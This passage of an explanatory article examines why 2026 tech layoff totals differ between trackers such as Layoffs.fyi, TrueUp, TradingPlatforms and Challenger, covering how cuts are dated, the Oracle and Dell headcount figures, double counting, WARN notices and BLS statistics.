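TradingPlatforms would need about 80 companies that Lee doesn't count to reach its total, if they averaged 223 layoffs each, as companies outside the four largest entries on Layoffs.fyi did on 2 September. A worldwide list could include that many, but TradingPlatforms could also reach the same total with no extra companies, by adding numbers for layoffs where Lee leaves the count blank. The published figures don't show how much each contributes, but matching TradingPlatforms' public dataset against an export of Lee's list would.

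### Does the 175,000 figure have a company list?

The summary of the Hindustan Times report names Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Meta but gives no numbers for them. All five are tech companies by any definition, so the names don't show how broadly the report defines tech.

TrueUp's count is the closest match for the 175,000 figure. AlgeriaTech reports it as 174,721 people in 520 layoffs, which is 48,962 more than the Layoffs.fyi figure it lists for 6 August. In the spring, TrueUp counted 30,000 layoffs at Oracle, 9,000 more than Layoffs.fyi had in September. If TrueUp hadn't lowered its Oracle number by August, that difference accounts for about 18 per cent of the gap.

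Cognizant probably explains little of the gap between the counts, because TrueUp's totals for April and early May, reported in CFO Brew, are too low to include 15,000 layoffs there. TrueUp counted about 18,600 layoffs in April, including those at Meta, which was cutting about 8,000 jobs. It counted nearly 16,000 in the first half of May, so 15,000 at Cognizant would have left fewer than 1,000 for all other companies, including PayPal, which had a large block on TrueUp's chart. TrueUp could still have added Cognizant later in the year.

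If it didn't, the two high counts are high for different reasons. TradingPlatforms' total depends heavily on one estimate for Cognizant, while TrueUp's includes a larger number for Oracle and about 40,000 more layoffs that no published company list accounts for.

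## When is a job cut counted, and how is its size set?

A tracker has to give each layoff a date and a size, and companies often make both hard to find. Months can pass between the first rumour and the last departure.

These choices matter most for the biggest entries. Oracle's 21,000 and Dell's 11,000 make up a quarter of the Layoffs.fyi count of 10 September. Each number is the fall in the company's staff over a financial year that began in 2025, not a count of layoffs. Nearly all of Dell's fall, and probably a large part of Oracle's, happened before 2026.

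### What dates can a single cut have?

A job cut can have at least five dates: when the press first reports it, when the company announces it, when the company files a legal notice, the employees' last working day, and when a later filing shows the smaller workforce. Oracle's spring 2026 layoffs had most of these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Number known that day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | The trade press reports an investment bank's estimate | Up to 30,000 |
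| 5 March | Bloomberg reports that Oracle is planning layoffs | "Thousands" |
| 31 March | Oracle emails employees, who stop work the same day | None from Oracle |
| 1 April | Oracle gives notice of its layoffs in California | 702 in California |
| 1 June | The California layoffs take effect | 702 in California |
| About 22 June | Oracle publishes its annual report | 21,000 fewer staff than a year earlier |

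The February estimate came from the bank TD Cowen. Capacity's *Could Oracle cut 30,000 jobs to fund AI data centre growth?* (2026) reported it as a number of jobs Oracle might cut to pay for new data centres. A month later, Bloomberg wrote only of layoffs in the thousands, according to Fortune (2026).

The Next Web (2026) reported that Oracle sent termination emails to employees in several countries at about 6 a.m. on 31 March. Oracle immediately cut off their access to its systems. The company gave no total, so the table has no date for a public announcement.

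Many of the American employees probably stayed on the payroll for two more months. The Mercury News (2026) reported that Oracle's WARN notices for its California offices gave 1 June as the approximate layoff date. CaliforniaWarn's *Oracle America Layoffs* lists four of these notices, covering 702 people.

As a result, lists and articles give different months for the same layoffs. Skillsyncer puts Oracle's layoffs in March, Helhoski and VanderKnyff date them to 6 April, and Business Standard says Oracle announced them in June. The choice of date would change a monthly chart but not the total for the year.

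Annual totals can differ when a company announces layoffs in one year and employees leave in the next. Suppose a company announces 1,000 layoffs on 15 December 2025 with 60 days' notice, so the employees leave on 13 February 2026. A tracker that uses announcement dates counts them in 2025, and one that uses departure dates counts them in 2026.

### Which date does each tracker use?

A table in LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs* (2026), published on 2 May, is the best guide to how Roger Lee dates the entries on Layoffs.fyi. LatestLY doesn't name a tracker, but the table is probably a copy of Lee's list, because its total of 92,272 fits the "over 92,000" that Helhoski and VanderKnyff reported in late April. LatestLY counts 80 companies and Helhoski and VanderKnyff roughly 98, perhaps because LatestLY left out companies with no layoff figure.

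| Company | Date in LatestLY's table | Date the company made the cut public |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 22 January | 28 January |
| Dell | 14 March | 16 March |
| Oracle | 31 March | No public announcement; emails sent on 31 March |
| Meta | 17 April | 23 April |

The Amazon and Meta dates are each six days before the company's announcement and are probably the days reporters first published a number. Oracle's date is much later than the first press report, perhaps because Lee was waiting for proof that the layoffs had begun. Dell's date is a Saturday, two days before the filing that gave the number, and may be a mistake.

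None of the four dates depends on when people left. The 8,000 employees Meta cut lost their jobs in May, according to Compare the Cloud, but the entry is dated April. TrueUp also seems to date cuts by their announcement, because its April total already included Meta's. According to Compare the Cloud, TradingPlatforms tracks "layoff announcements and WARN filings since January", but it isn't clear whether the firm dates a WARN notice by its filing or by the day the layoffs take effect.

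Counting job cuts when they are announced is practical because companies publicise their plans but rarely publish a list of departures. However, a tracker can then count a job years before the person in it leaves. PayPal planned to spread its cuts over two to three years, but Layoffs.fyi includes all 4,760 jobs in its 2026 count.

An announcement can also include unfilled jobs. Meta announced 8,000 layoffs and said it would close 6,000 open roles, according to Helhoski and VanderKnyff. LatestLY's table lists only the 8,000 layoffs. A tracker that counted every job Meta planned to remove would have listed 14,000.

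### Where did the five Oracle numbers come from?

Oracle has appeared in the trackers with at least five different totals. None of them is a number of layoffs that Oracle has confirmed.

| Total | Where it appeared | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | LatestLY's table; TrueUp | Top of TD Cowen's estimate |
| 30,254 | Skillsyncer | The same, plus 254 layoffs in California |
| 25,254 | TradingPlatforms, up to June | Middle of TD Cowen's estimate, plus the same 254 |
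| 25,754 | TradingPlatforms, from July | The same, plus about 500 in Romania |
| 21,000 | Layoffs.fyi, by September | Fall in Oracle's staff over its financial year |

By the day of the emails, TD Cowen's estimate was 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts, according to The Next Web, which added that Oracle hadn't confirmed a total. Many lists then used the top of the range. Within weeks, Helhoski and VanderKnyff stated as fact that Oracle had laid off 30,000 workers.

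The 254 extra layoffs in Skillsyncer's and TradingPlatforms' counts are almost certainly from 2025. In January 2026, Storyboard18 reported that Oracle was about to lay off 254 people in the San Francisco Bay Area: 187 in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara. Outlook Business' *Oracle's Global Layoff Drive Continues; Hundreds of Jobs Cut Across US Cities* had given the same three numbers months earlier, and LayoffCheck's *Oracle Layoffs* dates the 254 layoffs to September 2025.

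The legal notices confirm this for two of the three offices. LayoffTracker's *Oracle America Inc* shows that Oracle gave notice of the 31 Santa Clara layoffs on 2 September 2025, effective 3 November. LayoffTracker has the same dates for the 36 in Pleasanton. It is far more likely that a news site recycled an old notice than that Oracle cut the same numbers of jobs at the same three offices a second time.

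The trackers therefore seem to have added an old layoff to a round estimate, which was 30,000 for Skillsyncer and 25,000 for TradingPlatforms. Most of each total is a bank's estimate, although ending in 254 makes it look like an exact count.

TradingPlatforms may not have done the addition itself. IT Edge News (2026) reported the same 25,254 from a list by the currency firm RationalFX, when that list's total for the year was only 78,557. RationalFX used the same sources that HR Dive names for TradingPlatforms. The two firms probably share data or copy from each other.

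The rise to 25,754 came soon after job cuts in Romania. Oracle announced about 526 dismissals there on 25 June, according to Eurofound, the European Union agency that studies working life. Compare the Cloud puts the Romanian cuts at roughly 600 and mentions them alongside the new total. TradingPlatforms raised its number by exactly 500, so it may have rounded the Romanian figure down.

The 21,000 comes from Oracle's own accounts. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the SEC, says the company had about 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026. It had about 162,000 a year earlier, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026). The difference of 21,000, or 13 per cent, matches both of Business Standard's figures for Oracle's layoffs.

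Oracle's report doesn't give a number of layoffs. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026) correctly described the 21,000 figure as the difference between Oracle's staff numbers at the start and end of the year. Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) treated it as the number of people who lost their jobs, and Layoffs.fyi does the same.

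If LatestLY's table was copied from Lee's list, he listed 30,000 layoffs at Oracle in early May and later lowered that figure by 9,000. He probably lowered it soon after the report came out in June, but a revision in late August, partly offset by new layoffs, could also explain the 3,000 fall in his count.

### Why is a net headcount change not a layoff count?

A *net headcount change* is the difference between a company's staff numbers on two dates. Layoffs are only one of the things that affect it. Resignations and retirements make the fall larger, and hiring makes it smaller:

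fall in staff = layoffs + resignations and retirements − new hires

The formula leaves out headcount changes from buying or selling a business. In the example below, two companies each lay off 1,000 people and lose another 600 who resign or retire. They differ only in how many people they hire.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Layoffs | −1,000 | −1,000 |
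| Resignations and retirements | −600 | −600 |
| New hires | +100 | +1,200 |
| Staff at the end of the year | 8,500 | 9,600 |
| Net headcount change | −1,500 | −400 |

A tracker that used the net change would list 1,500 layoffs at Company A, which is 50 per cent too high, and 400 at Company B, which is 60 per cent too low.

Oracle's 21,000 could be too high or too low as a count of layoffs. If 5 per cent of its 162,000 employees resigned and it replaced none of them, about 8,100 of the 21,000 were resignations and 12,900 were layoffs. If it hired 9,000 more people than resigned or retired, it laid off 30,000, the figure in the spring lists.

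There is some evidence that Oracle kept hiring. The company says in its annual report that it filled 20 per cent of its open positions above entry level with existing employees. Outside hires presumably filled many of the others. But the report doesn't give the number of new hires, so we can't tell how many layoffs the 21,000 figure leaves out.

Oracle's spending on the layoffs doesn't settle the question either. Its restructuring plan for the year had cost $1.8 billion by 31 May, mostly for severance. That averages about $86,000 a person if Oracle cut 21,000 jobs, or $60,000 if it cut 30,000, and both are plausible for a company with staff in rich and poor countries.

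### How much of Oracle's fall belongs to 2025?

Oracle's financial year ran from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026, so seven of its twelve months were in 2025. The 254 Bay Area employees left in that period. Outlook Business also mentions August 2025 notices for 101 employees in Seattle and 188 in Redwood City and Pleasanton. Together, these notices cover 543 people.

The restructuring costs suggest that the true number is much larger. Fortune reported on 9 March that Oracle had already recorded about $826 million of costs under the plan. The latest accounts available that day ended on 30 November 2025, so Oracle had recorded about 46 per cent of the year's $1.8 billion by then.

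If the job cuts followed the same timing as the costs, about 9,600 of the 21,000 jobs went before December 2025 and about 11,400 after it. This estimate is rough because companies can record severance before people leave, which would put more of the cuts in 2026, and because severance usually costs far more for an American employee than for an Indian one.

The 21,000 may also leave out some people who lost their jobs in 2026. The California layoffs took effect on 1 June, one day after Oracle counted its staff. If the 702 people on those notices were still on the payroll on 31 May, they are among the 141,000 staff Oracle counted, so the 21,000 doesn't include them. Oracle also still owed $567 million of the $1.8 billion at that point, and some of that was probably for people whose jobs hadn't formally ended.

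Legal notices can't supply a better total. Another page titled *Oracle Layoffs* lists 19 of the company's WARN notices in five states between May 2025 and April 2026, covering 2,629 workers. American law doesn't require notices for employees in other countries, where Oracle had 92,000 of its 141,000 staff, or for small layoffs in the United States.

### When did Dell's 11,000 jobs go?

Dell's number has the same origin as Oracle's, but its timing is clearer. On 16 March 2026, Dell filed an annual report showing that its staff had fallen from 108,000 to 97,000, according to CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent*. The report covers the financial year that ended on 30 January 2026.

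Eleven months of that year were in 2025 and one was in 2026. If the 11,000 jobs were lost at a steady rate, about 10,100 went in 2025 and about 900 in January 2026. The March date on Layoffs.fyi is when the public learned of the reduction, which was already complete. A count based on departure dates would put most of it in 2025, which affects any comparison between the two years.

The 11,000 may not all have been layoffs, either. In the annual report, Dell Technologies attributes the fall to "employee reorganizations, limitation of external hiring, and other actions". When a company limits hiring, its staff shrinks as people resign and aren't replaced. Fox 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* noted at the time that nobody knew how many of the 11,000 had been laid off.

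Some of Dell's job reductions were certainly layoffs, because the company spent $569 million on severance in fiscal 2026. It had spent $693 million the year before, when its staff also fell by about 10 per cent, according to the Reuters report *Dell workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2026, filing shows*, on LexisNexis's site. A tracker that treats each March filing as a new layoff will keep putting Dell's cuts in the wrong year.

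This may also be why TradingPlatforms seems to have listed few or no layoffs at Dell. A headcount in an annual report is neither a layoff announcement nor a WARN notice, so leaving Dell out would be reasonable.

### How should a tracker divide Amazon's cuts?

Amazon's cuts are easier to count because it published its own numbers. It announced 14,000 cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 more on 28 January 2026. *Compare the Cloud* calls the January cuts the second phase of a downsizing that began in October, so the two announcements belong to one programme of about 30,000 cuts.

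Layoffs.fyi counts the 16,000 in 2026 and adds 1,267 from Amazon's four other events that year. This is correct for a tracker that dates cuts by announcement, and it counts nobody twice. But if Amazon had announced all 30,000 in October, the 2025 total would have been 16,000 higher and the 2026 total 16,000 lower, even if no employee's departure date had changed.

Counting employees when they leave would divide the programme differently again. American employees given 60 days' notice in late October would have left just before New Year, while anyone given longer notice then would have been counted in 2026. Those given 60 days' notice on 28 January would have left at the end of March.

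### How can a tracker count the same job twice?

Double counting is especially likely when a company announces a worldwide plan and the press later reports the cuts in each country as news.

In early September, newspapers reported that PayPal was cutting 220 jobs in India, about 4 per cent of its staff there. Business Standard explains that these cuts are part of the multi-year plan PayPal had laid out earlier in 2026. Layoffs.fyi had already listed 4,760 job cuts under that plan. Adding the 220 would have raised the total to 4,980, although PayPal hadn't increased the number of jobs it meant to cut.

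Lee seems to have avoided this mistake, since PayPal's total on Layoffs.fyi was still 4,760 on 10 September. However, Business Standard lists PayPal among the companies that cut more than 6,000 tech jobs in the first ten days of September. If that figure includes the 220, adding it to an August total that already contains PayPal's whole plan would count those jobs twice.

A tracker could count Oracle's reported cuts of about 3,000 jobs in India twice, depending on which Oracle total it starts from.

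A tracker that starts from 21,000 could safely add the 3,000 layoffs in India reported in early September, provided they are new, because the 21,000 covers jobs that had gone by 31 May. Oracle's annual report also shows that more cuts were coming. The company expected its restructuring plan to cost up to $2.1 billion, about $300 million more than it had recorded. At $86,000 per job, that would pay for about 3,500 more cuts, and for many more if they were in India.

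Adding the 3,000 to a total of 25,754 or 30,000 would be riskier. TD Cowen estimated how many jobs Oracle would cut in total, so its estimate may already include the later layoffs in India. The roughly 500 jobs that TradingPlatforms appears to have added for Romania may also be counted twice for the same reason.

Layoffs.fyi still listed 21,000 job cuts at Oracle on 10 September, so Lee had apparently not added the Indian layoffs. If those layoffs happened, his Oracle total omits about 3,000 people who lost their jobs in 2026. The total also includes thousands of jobs that Oracle probably cut in 2025.

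The same people can also be counted in two different years. A tracker that listed Oracle's 254 Bay Area layoffs in September 2025 and then entered the full 21,000 in 2026 has counted those people in both years. To correct this, the tracker would have to subtract from its 2026 entry every Oracle layoff recorded between June and December 2025. Lee appears not to have done this, since the entry is a round 21,000.

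## What do US-only counts and official statistics show?

The best-known American count of tech job cuts is higher than Layoffs.fyi's worldwide count. *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) recorded 155,126 technology cuts at US-based employers from January to August. It is published by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Layoffs.fyi had 123,305 cuts on 2 September.

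Challenger counts only cuts by US-based employers, but its count almost certainly includes jobs they cut abroad. It also includes buyouts, which a list of layoffs would normally leave out. Official statistics cover only jobs in the United States. They show that employment in the "information" sector was shrinking in August, but that doesn't prove that layoffs rose in 2026.

### What are Challenger's technology figures?

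Challenger reports each month on announced job cuts in 30 industries. The table gives its running totals for technology.

| Period | 2026 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 139,156 | 76,214 | +83% |
| January to July | 149,023 | 89,251 | +67% |
| January to August | 155,126 | 102,239 | +52% |
| January to October | 171,501 | 141,159 | +21% |

The June figures come from the firm's *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026), and the July figures come from its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026). The October 2026 total comes from Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (2026). The October 2025 total is the full-year figure of 154,445 in the *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), minus the November and December cuts.

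The percentage rise shrank so quickly because the cuts came early in 2026 and late in 2025. Employers announced 71,603 technology cuts in April and May 2026, or 46 per cent of the total to August. In August they announced only 6,103, the fewest in any month of 2026 up to then. They had announced 38,920 in September and October 2025.

Announced job cuts rose in technology but fell across all industries combined. The overall total through August was 41 per cent lower than a year earlier, mainly because the federal government had cut so many jobs in early 2025. Excluding government, it was 15 per cent lower.

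Challenger doesn't seem to have revised its technology figures during the year, since the eight monthly numbers, from 22,291 in January to 6,103 in August, add up to exactly its total of 155,126. That total is therefore steadier than Lee's, but an early overestimate may stay in it for months.

### How does Challenger define technology?

The monthly Challenger reports do not define technology, so the best guide to what the category covers is how the firm classifies particular companies. The January *Challenger Report* (2026) lists Amazon's 16,000 cuts under technology, although it has separate categories for retail and warehousing.

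Electronics, financial technology and telecommunications are also separate categories, so PayPal's 4,760 cuts are probably not in the technology total. The *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) shows 5,731 cuts in financial technology in May, when the press reported PayPal's plan, compared with 672 in the previous four months combined.

Adding those three industries to technology gives 175,460 cuts for January to August. That is close to TrueUp's 175,196 and the "over 175,000" in Hindustan Times, but it must be a coincidence, because Challenger released its August figures on 3 September, two days after the newspaper's report and about a month after TrueUp reached its number.

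### Do jobs abroad count?

None of Challenger's 2026 reports says outright whether jobs abroad count, but the Dell entry strongly suggests that they do.

According to the *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), the month's 18,720 technology cuts came primarily from a workforce reduction that Dell disclosed in its annual filing. If "primarily" means more than half, Challenger counted at least 9,361 cuts at Dell. Helhoski and VanderKnyff note that Dell cut nearly 11,000 jobs worldwide, so at least 85 per cent of those jobs would have to be in the United States for a US-only count to reach 9,361.

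Challenger's state tables support the same conclusion. They assign each cut to the location of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, and the state figures add up to the national total, with no row for other countries. Any foreign job that Challenger counts must therefore appear under a US state. Texas, where Dell is based, had 15,793 cuts in March, after 1,560 in January and February combined.

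Dell's entry also shows that Challenger has the same dating problem as Layoffs.fyi, since nearly all of those jobs had gone before 2026.

Some of the cuts Challenger counts may not be layoffs. CME Group (2026), a financial exchange operator that summarises Challenger's report for traders, warns that the report doesn't separate layoffs from attrition, where people leave and aren't replaced. CME Group adds that some cuts may be unfilled posts and others may never happen. When a company announces a range or a plan lasting several years, Challenger records the announced figure.

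### Did the Financial Times make its own count?

According to PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 26 July that American tech companies had cut close to 140,000 jobs in 2026, citing its own analysis of company filings and data from Challenger.

The 140,000 total almost certainly comes from Challenger, whose latest technology figure at the time was 139,156. The newspaper's comparison with 2025 also fits Challenger's data. Digi.no's *Store jobbkutt i amerikanske tekselskaper til tross for KI-boom* (2026), a Norwegian summary, says that nearly as many tech workers had lost their jobs so far in 2026 as in all of 2025. Challenger's June total was 90 per cent of its full-year figure for 2025, whereas 140,000 would already have been well above Layoffs.fyi's count for that year.

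The Financial Times put tech at more than a third of announced US layoffs, but the 139,156 tech cuts Challenger had recorded were only 31 per cent of its 443,604 total across all industries. The June *Challenger Report* (2026) says "nearly a third". Excluding government cuts raises the share to 33 per cent, just short of a third. The newspaper may have rounded loosely or used a different base.

The Financial Times probably used the company filings for its breakdown by employer, which attributed nearly 50,000 cuts to Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January, the 21,000 fall in Oracle's staff, Meta's 8,000 cuts in April and Microsoft's 4,800 in July add up to 49,800. The breakdown would then be the newspaper's own work, but the 140,000 figure is not independent support for Challenger's number.

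### How can a US count exceed a worldwide one?

Restricting a count to American employers excludes relatively few layoffs. The four largest entries on Layoffs.fyi are all American companies, and TradingPlatforms attributes about 81 per cent of its worldwide total to companies with US headquarters. A US-only count can therefore be as large as a worldwide one if its rules for including cuts are slightly looser.

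Challenger's total through July was 23,264 higher than the Layoffs.fyi count of 6 August. Buyouts at Microsoft probably explain more than a third of the difference. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Microsoft had offered voluntary retirement to 7 per cent of its US workforce, or nearly 8,750 people. The April *Challenger Report* (2026) lists 9,295 cuts as voluntary severance or buyouts, compared with 361 in the first quarter. Subtracting the other months from the state totals leaves 9,646 cuts in April for Washington, Microsoft's home state.

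If that is the Microsoft entry, Challenger counted everyone who received the offer, including people who turned it down. Layoffs.fyi lists 4,800 cuts at Microsoft, so Lee seems to have left the offer out.

Cuts at Cognizant may explain much of the rest. New Jersey, where the company is based, had 12,688 cuts in June, against 2,354 in May and 2,125 in July. Technology was the only industry with more than 4,300 cuts nationwide in June, so most of New Jersey's jump was probably at a tech company. The higher press estimate for Cognizant started at 12,000. If New Jersey's June count included that many Cognizant cuts, all other employers in the state combined would have made only 688, which is low but possible.

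This is a guess, since the state table names no companies. If it is right, Microsoft's offer and Cognizant add up to 20,750, or 89 per cent of the gap. They would not explain the whole difference, because Layoffs.fyi includes companies that Challenger's technology total leaves out, such as Ericsson and probably PayPal, and other entries in Challenger's total must offset those.

Oracle's part in the gap is unclear. The company had released no total when Challenger wrote its March report. Challenger can't have included the 21,000 from Oracle's annual report in its June count, because its technology total for that month was only 15,503. It may have used an earlier press estimate, or counted only part of the layoffs.

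### What do WARN notices cover?

WARN notices are better for checking a particular layoff than for counting all layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, which requires them, generally applies to employers with at least 100 full-time workers. These employers must give notice if they close a site, or a unit within one, and at least 50 full-time workers there lose their jobs.

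For a layoff without a closure, the employer must give notice if it lays off 500 or more full-time workers at the site, or 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the site's full-time staff. The table applies this rule to four hypothetical layoffs.

| Workers laid off at one site | Full-time staff at the site | Share | Federal notice required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 50% | No |
| 60 | 150 | 40% | Yes |
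| 60 | 600 | 10% | No |
| 500 | 5,000 | 10% | Yes |

A company that lays off 400 people, 40 at each of ten offices, may therefore file nothing. But the law combines some layoffs at the same site within 90 days, so an employer can't always avoid notice by splitting a layoff into rounds.

Some states have stricter rules. California's law covers sites that have employed 75 or more people and requires notice of any layoff of 50 or more, whatever share of the staff that is, so a layoff of 60 people at a site of 600 would need a notice. A national total of WARN notices therefore partly reflects where companies have their offices.

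The notices also miss most small startups, jobs abroad and people who accept a buyout. The law doesn't count part-time workers towards its thresholds, and it classes anyone hired within the previous six months as part-time, which matters for fast-growing tech companies.

A layoff notice filed with a state normally names the employer and the site, and gives the number of workers affected and the expected date. LayoffTracker uses only these notices, so readers can trace each of its figures to a government record. This made it possible to date Oracle's Bay Area layoffs to 2025, although two trackers had apparently added them to 2026.

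### How does the official survey count layoffs?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures layoffs with its monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). The agency asks roughly 21,000 workplaces of all sizes how many people they hired and how many left, then uses the answers to estimate totals for the country and for each broad industry.

In a simplified example, the sampled workplaces employ 2 per cent of an industry's workers and report 500 layoffs, which scales up to an estimate of 25,000 for the whole industry. If one of those workplaces had laid off another 100 people, the estimate would be 30,000. The real method uses more elaborate weights, but estimates for a small industry can still jump from month to month by chance.

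A survey like JOLTS can pick up a single unannounced layoff at a ten-person firm, which a list of announcements would almost never include. JOLTS also counts people when they leave, so it excludes planned layoffs that a company later drops.

The BLS survey's "layoffs and discharges" category is broader than what the trackers record because it includes people fired for poor performance and seasonal workers whose jobs end. The survey counts resignations and retirements separately, so people who accept a buyout normally don't count as laid off. Because the BLS keeps individual employers' answers confidential, nobody can use the survey to check a layoff count for Oracle or Amazon.

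### Why is "information" not the same as tech?

The BLS has no single industry called tech. HCAMag's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026) explains that the closest broad category is information, which covers software, data processing, web hosting, publishing and broadcasting. The category also includes film production and telephone companies. Layoffs of newspaper reporters count toward the official figure for information, though few people would call them tech layoffs.

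Many tech jobs are in other categories. Designing computer systems for clients, which is much of Cognizant's business, counts as professional and business services, while making computers and chips counts as manufacturing. The BLS also classifies each workplace by its main activity, so one company can appear in several industries. Amazon's warehouses and data centres are in different industries in these statistics, whereas Layoffs.fyi lists all of Amazon's layoffs under one name.

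The counts also differ in which countries they cover. An Oracle employee laid off in India is missing from the US survey, but a tracker can include that person in Oracle's total.

### Do official statistics show a rise in 2026?

The information sector lost 23,000 jobs in August 2026, nearly three times its 12-month average loss of 8,000 a month, according to BLS payroll figures reported by HCAMag. The losses were spread across computing infrastructure and data processing, publishing, and broadcasting and content.

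These figures come from a different BLS survey, which counts the people on employers' payrolls. The monthly change is hires minus departures across a whole industry, so the loss can grow just because companies hire fewer people.

The August loss therefore doesn't show that layoffs in the sector rose in 2026. The right test is to compare JOLTS figures for layoffs and discharges in the information sector from January to August in both years. A clear rise would support the trackers, but a flat figure wouldn't prove them wrong, because large tech companies could be cutting more jobs while other information employers cut fewer.

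Official figures show that the information sector lost 23,000 jobs in August, but Challenger's count of announced technology cuts that month was its lowest of 2026 up to then. The delay between an announcement and a departure could explain part of this difference. Employers announced 53,745 technology cuts in May and June, and a worker given 60 days' notice in mid-June would leave in mid-August. The BLS also counts people as employed while they receive regular severance payments, which can further delay the recorded job losses.

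The official average loss of 8,000 jobs a month adds up to about 96,000 over a year, less than half the roughly 207,000 technology cuts Challenger recorded in the 12 months to August. Both figures can be right, because Challenger's total probably includes jobs abroad and planned cuts that companies had not yet made, while new hires reduce the official net loss.

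## Did 2026 layoffs pass the 2025 total by August?

By the start of August, Layoffs.fyi's 2026 count had passed its total for all of 2025, but the counts from TrueUp and TradingPlatforms were still well below their 2025 totals. Layoffs.fyi counted 122,606 layoffs in 2025. TrueUp counted 245,953, about twice as many, so the 175,196 layoffs it had counted by early August 2026 were 71 per cent of its 2025 total.

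The Layoffs.fyi result is also fragile. On 2 September, the 2026 count exceeded the 2025 total by only 699, and moving Dell's cuts to 2025, when most of them happened, would put 2026 more than 21,000 below 2025. The evidence that layoffs came faster in 2026 than in 2025 is stronger, although in the Layoffs.fyi data almost all of the increase in pace came in the first three months.

### How does each count compare with its own 2025 total?

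| Count | 2026 so far | All of 2025 | 2026 as a share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi, 2 September | 123,305 | 122,606 | 100.6% |
| Challenger technology cuts, 31 August | 155,126 | 154,445 | 100.4% |
| TrueUp, early August | 175,196 | 245,953 | 71% |
| TradingPlatforms, 8 August | 163,427 | About 246,000 | 66% |

Notebookcheck reported on 2 August that Layoffs.fyi's 2026 count had passed its 2025 total, and *2026 Tech Layoffs Already Exceed the 2025 Total* (Semjonova, 2026) reported the same on 6 August. The 2026 count was ahead in every snapshot, but its lead varied widely. The lead was 3,153 on 6 August, according to the figures in IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026), and 3,699 about a week later. It fell to 699 on 2 September, after Lee's apparent revision, and then rose to 5,930 by 10 September.

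Challenger's count of technology cuts by US-based employers passed its 2025 total during August, and by almost the same margin, 681.

TrueUp's count had not passed its 2025 total even by late October. Gonzales gives it as 196,349 on 23 October, which is 49,604 short.

The 2025 figure for TradingPlatforms is less certain, because the 246,000 that Dayanand compares with the firm's July count is probably TrueUp's rounded total. RationalFX, a currency firm whose data closely resembles TradingPlatforms', published a 2025 total of 244,851, according to ITEdgeNews. Using that number instead raises the July count's share of the 2025 total from 66 to 67 per cent.

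### What goes wrong when a comparison mixes trackers?

Comparing one tracker's 2026 count with another's 2025 total mostly measures the difference between the trackers. Setting the "over 175,000" in Hindustan Times against Layoffs.fyi's 2025 total of 122,606 suggests that layoffs had already risen by 43 per cent. Comparing Layoffs.fyi's 2026 count of 123,305 with TrueUp's 2025 total of 245,953 makes it look as if 2026 was only halfway to the previous year's total.

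Gulf News' *180K job cuts* (2025) made a similar comparison a year earlier. It reported RationalFX's count of 180,094 layoffs by 1 October 2025 and said that 2025 could "rival or exceed" the 2024 total, although that count was already well above the 152,000 cuts it gave for 2024. The 152,000 figure matches Layoffs.fyi's total for 2024, and Layoffs.fyi had counted nearly 90,000 layoffs in 2025 by then. Its final 2025 total was 20 per cent below its 2024 total.

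Articles can also give a company count from the wrong year. Outlook Business' *Tech Layoffs 2025* (2025) cites Layoffs.fyi for 122,549 layoffs at 551 companies, but 551 is the company count for 2024. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Tech Company Layoffs Of 2025* (2025) reports the same number of layoffs at 257 companies, as of 19 December.

The easiest way to avoid these mistakes is to take both years from the same page, such as the front page of Layoffs.fyi.

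### Why do the 2025 totals differ by a factor of two?

TrueUp counted 123,347 more layoffs in 2025 than Layoffs.fyi did. Its total covered 783 layoff events, according to the recruitment firm Index.dev (2026), while Layoffs.fyi listed 278 companies. One company can have several layoff events, so these numbers don't show how many more employers TrueUp included.

RationalFX's data shows more clearly what a high total contains, because the firm ranked companies by size. Its total is within half a per cent of TrueUp's, but RationalFX used TrueUp as a source, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

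IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), a blog post from an engineers' society, lists the largest entries in what appears to be RationalFX's October count. They are Intel with 33,900 layoffs, Microsoft with 19,215, the Indian IT services firm Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) with 12,000, the consulting firm Accenture with 11,000 and the Japanese manufacturer Panasonic with 10,000.

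Intel's number is probably about 10,000 too high. In July 2025, the company said it expected to end the year with 75,000 "core" workers, a count that excludes subsidiaries, according to Fortune (2025). That would be 24,500 fewer than the 99,500 it had a year earlier. Outlook Business' *Big Tech Layoffs 2025* (2025) puts Intel's cuts at around 24,000.

The 33,900 figure is the difference between 108,900 and the 75,000 target. Outlook Business gives Intel's whole workforce, including subsidiaries, as 109,800, which is 108,900 with two digits swapped. The compiler most likely started from a headcount that included subsidiaries and subtracted a target that excluded them. Even the 24,500 figure isn't purely layoffs, because Intel planned to reach its target partly by not replacing people who left.

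Fortune reports that Microsoft laid off about 6,000 people in May 2025 and 9,000 in July. IEEE ComSoc's list gives 19,215 for Microsoft, about 4,200 more than those two rounds combined, and may include smaller rounds.

It isn't clear whether Layoffs.fyi lists TCS, Accenture and Panasonic. If it lists none of them, and counts 24,000 layoffs at Intel and 15,000 at Microsoft, these five companies account for about 47,100, or 39 per cent, of the 122,245-layoff gap between RationalFX's total and Lee's. The remaining 75,000 or so must come from smaller entries, including cuts whose size Lee left blank, and from companies added to the list after October.

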